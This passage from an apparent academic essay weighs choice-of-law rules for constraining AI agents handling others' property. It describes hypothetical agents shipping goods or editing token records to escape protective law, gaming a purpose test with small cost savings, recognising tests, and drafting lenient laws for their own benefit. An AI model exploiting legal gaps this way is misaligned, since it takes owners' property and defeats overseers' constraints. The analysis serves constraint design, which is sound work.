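The figures warrant caution for two reasons. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had agreed, which probably removed many hard questions and raised scores on the easier task. This filtering also makes the poor matching results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro surprising, since earlier models from the same companies had agreed on those questions. GPT-5.6 placed each jurisdiction's conclusion correctly about half the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have matched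 all three conclusions only about 11 per cent of the time, but it did so 43.7 per cent of the time. Its mistakes mostly fell on the same questions, which may point to trouble with the task's format as well as confusion about the law.

The questions also specify which laws to consider, so a high score doesn't show that a model could choose the governing law from the facts. They cover five fields of law, none of which is property law.

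When a user doesn't name a country, a chatbot has to assume one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the assumption depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. Language then acts as an accidental connecting factor, and an operator could change the law that its agent assumes just by translating the instructions.

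### Tests and programs for choice-of-law rules

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains why choosing the right law is hard to automate, but it does not test any systems. A system has to keep the questions of forum and governing law apart, and it needs the version of the law that was in force at the relevant time. Linna and Linna suggest that one AI agent could identify the court, another could identify the governing law, and a third could review the answers. But each agent would still have to interpret connecting factors such as habitual residence, which often leave room for judgment.

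Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, did test the question of which court can hear a case. Two graduate students in private international law wrote 60 invented cases under EU rules and agreed on the answers. The researchers ran each case three times under four conditions:

- a basic prompt;
- the prompt with relevant legal texts added;
- the same, with a strict format for the answer;
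- the same again, with automatic checks, one chance to correct mistakes, and a block on answers that still failed.

The experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026, so these results are not from the paper's first version. The full set of checks did best on a combined measure of format, compliance with the rules and agreement with the students' answers. The checks can catch an answer whose conclusion does not fit the provisions it cites, but the experiment did not cover the choice of governing law.

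In 2011 Phan Minh Dung and Giovanni Sartor published a logic of private international law that encodes both questions and treats each legal system as a separate module. In *Winkworth*, an English module would classify the dispute as one about title, find that the sale took place in Italy, and query an Italian module on whether the buyer became the owner. Renvoi would arise if the query also required the Italian module to apply its own choice-of-law rules. If each module's queries required this of the other, the question could go back and forth forever.

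Ken Satoh and colleagues developed PROLEG, a system that records legal rules and their exceptions. They built it for Japanese civil law and later used it to encode rules on jurisdiction and choice of law.

A person can inspect every step such a program takes, which is difficult with a language model's answer. But someone still has to supply the facts, and the program cannot determine whether a buyer acted in good faith.

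An accurate program that lets a designer check compliance would also help an agent that wanted to shop for a law. The agent could use it to calculate s(f), in the earlier notation, for every set of facts within its reach, which would give it a list of places to send the crate.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that measures whether an agent moves assets across borders to satisfy a property constraint. Existing experiments test parts of that behaviour, such as finding a gap in the rules or matching a rule to a country, but combining their percentages would not give a valid estimate of the whole.

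A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could put an agent in charge of simulated warehouses in countries A and B and tell it to make money while respecting whatever property the law recognizes. In one version, both countries would protect the owner of a stored crate, while in the other, B would let the warehouse keep it. Moving the crate from A to B would cost 5 and bring no other benefit, so an agent that moved it only in the second version would be doing it because of the law.

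The researchers could then add an innocent reason to move the crate, such as a saving of 6 on storage. Some agents would ship it whether or not B's law favoured the warehouse, so the difference between the two shipping rates would measure the effect of the law. If agents shipped 40 per cent of crates when the laws matched and 70 per cent when B's law favoured the warehouse, the law would account for 30 percentage points.

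How the agent learned about B's law would also affect what the test measured. If the prompt explained the law, the test would measure only whether the agent used a gap it had been shown. If the agent had to look the law up, a low rate might mean either that it respected Ann's ownership or that it never noticed the difference. Choi and colleagues point out that strong models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so even a well-designed simulation might mislead.

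## Rules for fixing the governing law in the constraint

A designer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's restraint can write a choice-of-law rule into the constraint. In the earlier notation, the agent may do a to x only if Permitted(a, x, s(f)), where f is the facts and s is the rule that maps them to a legal system. The proposals for law-following AI described earlier don't specify s, so the requirements, definitions and verdicts that follow are original analysis except where the text names an author.

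### Four requirements

A good rule should meet four requirements:

- The agent cannot turn a forbidden taking into a permitted one by its own acts (switching).
- The rule always names an owner, or says that nobody owns the thing (naming).
- Owners can work out in advance which law will protect them (foresight).
- The rule does not import laws that confiscate property, or that deny it to people because of their race, religion or nationality (confiscation).

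The switching requirement means that if Permitted(a, x, s(f)) is false, then Permitted(a, x, s(f′)) is false for every f′ that the agent can bring about alone. The agent's copies, its operator and anyone it pays count as part of the agent, because otherwise it could hire a carrier to move Ann's crate. Ann is not part of the agent, so she can still sell the crate or agree to a different law.

Confiscatory law can permit an agent to take things from the victims. It can also forbid an agent to give them back, by naming the state or a favoured buyer as the owner.

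### Seven candidate rules

| Rule | The agent may do a to x if |
|---|---|
| Named law | Permitted(a, x, N), where N is one country's law, fixed in advance |
| Present place | Permitted(a, x, L(p)), where p is the place of x when the agent acts |
| Prior place | Permitted(a, x, L(p₀)), where p₀ is the place of x just before the agent first did anything to it |
| Owner's home | Permitted(a, x, L(h)), where h is the home of the last person whose ownership nobody disputes |
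| Closest connection | Permitted(a, x, L*), where L* is the law with the highest score when the designer gives points for each tie to a country |
| Court prediction | q ≥ θ, where q is the chance that a named court would find that a violates nobody's property, and θ is a threshold such as 0.9 |
| Every connected law | Permitted(a, x, L) for every law L in K(f), the set of laws with a tie to the case |

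In all of these rules except court prediction, "law" means a country's property rules without its choice-of-law rules. If N were English law including its choice-of-law rules, the agent would be referred back to the law of the place. Under the present-place rule, as in real courts, a title gained in one country remains valid when the property moves to another.

The prior-place rule depends on when p₀ is set. If p₀ were reset with each act, the agent could ship Ann's crate to B, which law A allows because she agreed to it, and then keep the crate under law B. So p₀ has to stay fixed from the agent's first contact with the thing until the agent hands it over to somebody independent.

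### Three test cases

In the first case, a thief steals a painting from Ann in country A, where a thief can never pass good title. Bob buys it honestly in country B, whose law makes him the owner. He stores it in the agent's warehouse in B and lets the agent move it between sites. The agent could ship it to country C, where a warehouse may keep goods whose owner misses a one-month deadline.

In the second case, Ann, who lives in A, owns a token on a ledger copied across thousands of computers worldwide. The token's record names law A. The agent later takes over the system. It could edit the record to name law B, under which tokens are nobody's property, and then take the token.

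In the third, Ann has put a photograph online. Law A requires her permission to copy it for training a commercial model, and law B does not. The agent works for a company in A but could rent computers in B.

For court prediction, the table assumes that the designer names an English court.

| Rule | Who owns the painting after the deadline in C? | May the agent take the token? | May it copy the photograph in B? | Requirements at risk |
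|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named law | Whoever N favours | No, if N treats tokens as property | Only if N allows it | Foresight, confiscation |
| Present place | The agent | No answer | Yes | All four |
| Prior place | Bob | No answer, unless the record counts as a place | No clear answer | Naming, confiscation |
| Owner's home | Ann | No | No | Naming, confiscation |
| Closest connection | Probably Bob | Probably not | Unclear | Switching, foresight, confiscation |
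| Court prediction | Probably the agent | Probably not | Probably yes | Switching, naming |
| Every connected law | Ann and Bob must both consent | No | No | Naming |

The photograph example raises a doubt about the switching requirement, because whether the agent has switched laws depends on what x is. Ann has a separate copyright in each country, so copying the picture in B does not affect her copyright in A. If x is the national copyright, the agent has switched nothing and has only done something lawful in B, but if x is the picture, the agent has escaped law A. The designer has to choose between these descriptions, and choosing the picture would let the strictest country control copying everywhere.

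### One law for everything

Under the named-law rule, the agent cannot change N by moving, signing or registering anything. Cullen O'Keefe's early essay *Law-Following AI 1* (2022) is compatible with this rule because it defines a law-following AI by "some defined set" of human rules, not necessarily all laws.

This rule burdens people who live elsewhere. Suppose N is English law, and a woman in Lyon buys a chair in good faith soon after its theft in Paris. Four years later the chair is hers under French law, because the owner had only three years to reclaim it. Under English law the owner would have six years from the purchase. An agent selling the chair for her would therefore have to ask the theft victim's permission, although nobody involved has any tie to England.

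The rule also weakens the argument from democratic legitimacy. If Parliament changed English property law, agents would change how they treat owners all over the world, and most of those owners cannot vote in Britain.

### Rules based on a place or a person

As the earlier sections showed, the present-place rule lets the warehouse agent profit by shipping. Under the prior-place rule, law B still governs what the agent may do after it ships Bob's painting to C, so the agent pays for shipping without gaining anything.

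The agent can still choose which goods to handle. It could open its warehouses in C and wait for customers, whose goods would be in C before it touched them. That is less troubling than moving goods after it has them, because the customers sent the goods there themselves. The case is harder if a customer stole the goods and took them to C, particularly if the agent had advertised for such business.

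Things that the agent creates have no prior place. In the token case, somebody else had written law A into the record before the agent arrived, so a designer could use that record as the starting point. If the agent had designed the token, the earliest record would contain whatever law the agent chose.

The owner's-home rule works for both tokens and photographs, since the agent cannot move Ann. But buyers have to trace a thing's history to find out which law applies. An agent may also be unable to find out who owns a pseudonymous wallet or where that person lives. The agent would also have a reason to turn away customers from countries with strict laws. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that law-following agents might break discrimination law by relying on a proxy for a protected characteristic, and a person's home country could easily be a proxy for nationality.

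The home-law rule fails worst for people whose own government persecutes them. Lilly Cassirer Neubauer lived in Germany when she had to give up her Pissarro in 1939, so her home law was the law of the state that was robbing her. The prior-place rule gives the same result, because the painting was also in Germany.

### Scoring the connections

The closest-connection rule weighs several facts, but an agent can change enough of them to change which law governs. Suppose the designer gives three points for the owner's home and two each for the thing's original location, its present location, the law named in the storage contract and the warehouse company's head office. Ann's home and the crate's original location give law A five points. If the agent moves the crate to B and stores it with a company based there, under a contract that names law B, law B gets six.

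The designer could ignore every connection that the agent controls. Little would be left except Ann's home and the crate's original location, so the rule would combine the two rules based on those facts. It would still be hard to predict, and current models sometimes attribute legal rules to the wrong country.

### Predicting a named court

A constraint that names a court instead of a law adopts that court's choice-of-law rules. Naming an English court therefore brings in the English rules and their public policy exception, which helps against extreme confiscation. It does much less to stop people from shipping goods to another jurisdiction to change the governing law, because English courts generally accept that moving goods changes which law applies to later events. A French court might disregard a move made only to escape the law.

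O'Keefe and colleagues compare predicting how a court would rule with letting an agent reach its own view of the law. They worry that an agent forming its own view might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Prediction avoids this by relying on an existing human authority, but they note that some legal questions, such as those about rules that bind the executive branch, are unlikely ever to reach a court. Ownership disputes do reach court, but disputes over a cheap crate seldom do, so an agent may find few decisions that resemble its case.

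A threshold also lets some wrongful takings through. If θ is 0.9 and the agent performs a thousand acts that each have exactly a 90 per cent chance of being lawful, it should expect about a hundred to be unlawful. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance, ranging from probabilistic specifications to formal guarantees, among the choices a designer must make. A higher threshold produces fewer wrongful takings but more cases without an answer. If the court is 60 per cent likely to favour Ann and 40 per cent likely to favour Bob, the agent can't hand the painting to either.

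Relying on one court would give its judges unusual power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one American district judge changing how every law-following agent interprets the law, which would spread that judge's mistakes and increase the pressure on the courts. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. This would reduce the influence of any one judge, but all the judges would still come from one country.

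### When every connected law must permit the act

The every-law rule blocks arbitrage completely if ties to a legal system never lapse. The agent can then only add laws to K(f), so an original law that forbids the act still applies however many permissive laws the agent adds.

Different laws can name different owners of the same property. Suppose Ann learns that a painting stolen from her is in the agent's warehouse in B. She and Bob both demand it, and the agent has no claim of its own.

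| What the agent does | Law A, under which Ann owns the painting | Law B, under which Bob owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to Ann | Permits | Forbids |
| Gives it to Bob | Forbids | Permits |
| Keeps it despite both demands | Forbids | Forbids |

No single person's consent is enough, and the agent has no permitted option. The rule bars the agent from returning the painting to its rightful owner, no matter who has the better claim.

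A deadlock also gives weak claimants too much bargaining power. Suppose Ann and Bob each value the painting at 120, and a court would find for Ann nine times in ten. Ignoring legal costs, Bob's claim is worth about 12 in a settlement, but if the agent needs his consent, he can hold out for nearly 120. A third person, Carol, could hold out too by getting a foreign registry with lax checks to record her as the owner, unless the designer excludes ties that a claimant created for the dispute.

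*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a research agenda for AI agents that face inconsistent regulations from several jurisdictions. Researchers would first separate rules that are strictly incompatible from those that conflict only under some interpretations or implementations. They would then look for the largest set of duties that an agent can meet everywhere, and the business deploying the agent would choose a jurisdiction for any remaining conflicts.

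That approach suits duties such as record-keeping, where an agent can often follow the stricter rule. It does not help with Ann and Bob, since they cannot both be the sole owner. Leaving the choice to the deployer is also risky, because the warehouse company may itself gain from choosing law C.

The every-law rule could also slow down trade that nobody objects to. The workshop report notes that automatic compliance can lead to strict application of rarely enforced laws, even where legislators never intended it. An agent that has to satisfy every connected law would apply such laws from many countries at once. With a collection of photographs from a hundred countries, the agent might have to follow the strictest country's copyright law when copying any of them.

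### Two laws instead of all of them

A narrower rule would require permission under only two laws, that of the prior place and that of the present place:

Do a to x only if Permitted(a, x, L(p₀)) and Permitted(a, x, L(p)).

Checking the law of the prior place stops the agent from gaining by a move, and checking the law of the present place keeps it within the law where it is acting. If the agent moved a crate from A to B and checked only A's law, it might sell the crate after A's two-month notice period even if B required three months.

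In the painting case, the agent cannot keep the painting in C, because it belongs to Bob under law B. It can return the painting to him, since law C would also let the agent give it away. Law A is not one of the two laws, so Ann cannot block the return. Ann would reasonably object that the rule favours the person who bought her stolen painting. But Bob gained his title before the agent was involved, and a constraint on the agent does not have to settle his dispute with Ann. She can still sue Bob, and the agent should obey any court order.

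A thing can still have different owners under the two laws, though this should happen less often than with a long list of laws. Many legal systems let someone holding a thing that others claim ask a court to decide who should get it, a procedure American lawyers call interpleader. A constraint could always allow the agent to do this and to keep the thing safe until the court decides.

### Ignoring moves made to escape

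Some courts disregard a change made to evade the law. A designer could build a similar test into the constraint by replacing f with f⁻, the facts as they would be without any change the agent made to evade the law. The governing law would then be s(f⁻).

When the test is applied to a machine, the designer can rerun the agent's planning process with B's law made identical to A's and see whether the agent still ships the crate, whereas a judge cannot rerun a person's decision. If shipping costs 5 and saves 2 in storage, the agent should stay in A once the legal advantage disappears.

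The test fails when the move also has a benefit unrelated to the law. If shipping saves 6, the agent would gain 1 by going to B even without the legal advantage. The move then counts, and the agent also keeps a crate worth 100, for a total gain of 101. An agent trained under this test could learn to prefer plans that include a small saving of this kind.

The prior-place rule avoids the problem because it ignores the agent's own moves, whatever their purpose. The agent may ship the crate and keep the saving, but law A still determines what it may do with the crate. A purpose test is still useful for a contract clause, a company's registration or a token's record, which may have no prior place to rely on.

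Establishing an agent's purpose from a single decision is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) suggest several kinds of evidence, including the principal's instructions, the methods the developer used to steer the model and the written reasoning that some models produce before acting. They caution that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, so the absence of B's law from it would not prove that the law played no part.

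They also consider dropping the mental element from some offences. The test would then be whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. Under this test, the constraint would ignore a move if such a person would have expected it to weaken Ann's rights. Nobody would have to find out what the agent intended, but the test would catch many innocent moves, since a well-informed carrier knows which countries protect owners less.

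The strongest objection to all these tests is that traders need to rely on local law. A company that has brought goods to B wants to borrow against them, sell them and insure them under B's rules. But the constraint binds only the agent, so a local bank or an innocent buyer keeps whatever rights B's courts recognise. The agent can follow B's law for its own goods. It would need to record where other people's goods came from, but would look up the earlier law only when it wanted to keep or sell something without the owner's consent.

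### A moral minimum

None of the rules based on a place or a person excludes confiscatory law. A designer could add a minimum standard, M, that does not depend on the governing law:

Do a to x only if Permitted(a, x, s(f)) and a does not breach M.

Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as one possible source for such a minimum standard where domestic law falls short. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of property. A minimum standard only has to rule out some takings and does not have to identify the owner of a crate.

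Because M only adds prohibitions, it solves only half of the confiscation problem. Suppose a government takes Ann's painting because of her religion. M stops the agent from buying the painting, but if the agent already has it, the governing law still forbids returning it to her. To allow the return, the constraint would have to disregard the confiscatory rule, as the House of Lords did with Iraq's decree about the Kuwaiti aircraft.

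The main objection is that someone then has to decide which laws to disregard. People favoured tying the constraint to law partly to avoid writing a theory of ownership for the machine. Kolt and colleagues think it is clear that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases more ambiguous, such as a tax that mainly harms a politically powerless minority. They also warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually the rule of law.

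A short published list would answer much of this objection. People would decide in advance which laws the agent must disregard, such as those that take property from members of a named religion or ethnic group. The agent would apply the list but could not add to it, so it would miss new forms of persecution until somebody updated the list.

A broad minimum would also seriously restrict trade. Governments have often nationalised land, mines and oilfields with little or no compensation, and courts have usually recognised the new owners. If M covered every such taking, an agent might be unable to buy fuel from a state company whose oilfields belonged to someone else fifty years ago. A standard limited to discriminatory takings would block fewer sales, but it would leave many uncompensated owners without protection.

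### Asking a person

When the relevant laws disagree, the agent could stop and ask a human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that could support this. It registers AI systems and attaches legal instruments to them, with some clauses written as code. Before an agent acts, separate software checks the proposed act against those clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the person responsible. If that person approves, the software carries out only the exact act described.

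The obvious objection to referral is the time it takes. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) say that consulting human lawyers on every legal question would dramatically reduce an agent's efficiency. Referring only the cases where the laws disagree takes less time, but it can still be a lot of work. If an agent handles 10,000 consignments a day and the laws disagree about 2 per cent of them, it makes 200 referrals, which at 15 minutes each take 50 hours of work a day.

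Overloaded reviewers may also start approving everything. Blycha and colleagues describe several safeguards against this. The agent cannot suppress an escalation or create one itself. If there are too many escalations, the agent gets a narrower scope or a second approver is added. The system also records the name of the person who gave each approval. For some acts, a clause can require approval from two separately managed systems. These measures make careless approvals easier to trace, but a tired reviewer may still give them.

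A conflict of interest is the more serious objection to referral. If the reviewer works for the warehouse company, she may approve shipping Ann's crate to B for the same reason the agent proposed it. A second reviewer from the same company would not help much. The constraint could allow the reviewer to return the crate to a claimant or send the dispute to a court, but not to let the company keep it. While the agent waits, it should leave the crate where it is. If the contents are perishable, it could sell them and hold the money for whoever turns out to be the owner.

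Referral to a human works best as a last resort. Under the two-law rule, the agent would need it only if the prior and present laws disagreed about its proposed act and it had no permitted way to return the property or send the dispute to court.

### Who may choose the rule

Kolt and colleagues leave open who should choose the jurisdiction. Users are the worst choice for a property constraint, since they could choose a law that binds owners they have never dealt with. National legislatures have more legitimacy, but each can legislate only for its own country, so an operator could look for the country with the most lenient rule. A treaty would prevent this, though states have taken decades to agree on much narrower questions.

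Kolt (2026) suggests in *Superintelligence and Law* that law could fill a special section of an AI model's constitution that takes precedence over the rest. He notes that complying with the law is not currently among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution. A developer that added such a section would have to specify whose law applies or leave the agent to work that out.

A developer doesn't need public authority to make its own agent more cautious than the law requires. A person may refuse to keep a crate that local law would let him keep, without settling who owns it. The two-law rule works the same way when it stops the agent from taking something. A developer needs much more authority to make an agent disregard local law, for example by returning a painting that local courts say belongs to the state. The developer should leave that choice to a legislature or a court.

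Owners can foresee the rule only if developers publish it. Kolt and colleagues recommend that developers disclose more about their legal design decisions, including which jurisdiction's law they have told their systems to follow. Published rules would also help an operator find the most permissive agent, but owners could at least avoid warehouses that used that agent.

### Fixing the date as well as the country

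A rule can fix which country's law applies without fixing which version of it. Let Lₜ be law L as it stood on date t. The constraint then needs one rule to determine L and another to determine t.

Suppose Ann stores her crate in country A in 2027, when a warehouse must give two months' notice before selling a customer's goods. In 2028 the agent's operator drafts a bill that cuts the notice to a week, and A's parliament passes it. The crate has never moved, and law A still governs. The agent has to wait only a week if t is the date of the sale, but two months if t is the date Ann stored the crate.

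Blycha and colleagues choose the law "in force at the time of the act", which keeps the agent in line with what courts and police currently require. Kolt and colleagues see automatic updating as an advantage of tying AI systems to law, because democratic institutions can then correct the rules without the developer's help.

A moving date becomes riskier when AI systems help to write the law. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones less strictly, to make its own transactions easier. He also points out that several Claude models helped to write Claude's constitution, in many cases supplying first drafts of the text. He warns that AI systems might produce new rules so quickly that people could not know what the law was at a given time. Under any moving date, owners would then find it hard to foresee which rules would apply.

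Permanently fixing the date of the governing law would prevent an agent from benefiting from later changes, but it would also deny owners the benefit of reform. An agent whose copy of California law dated from 2023 would ignore the state's 2024 statute on looted art. A fixed date also gives no clear answer when a court later declares that a law was never valid, as happened in Honduras.

A compromise is to require that both versions of the law permit the action. The agent could sell Ann's crate only if the sale satisfied both the law on the day she stored it and the law on the day of the sale. New protections would apply immediately, and weakening a rule after she stored the crate would not help the agent.

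Requiring the agent to follow both versions of the law can bring back the deadlock when a reform moves rights from one person to another, as most property reforms do. If A's parliament decided that honest buyers should own stolen paintings after three years, the old law might favour Ann and the new one Bob. The older version should therefore apply only when the agent or its operator would gain from the change. In a dispute between Ann and Bob, the agent should follow whichever version a court would apply today.
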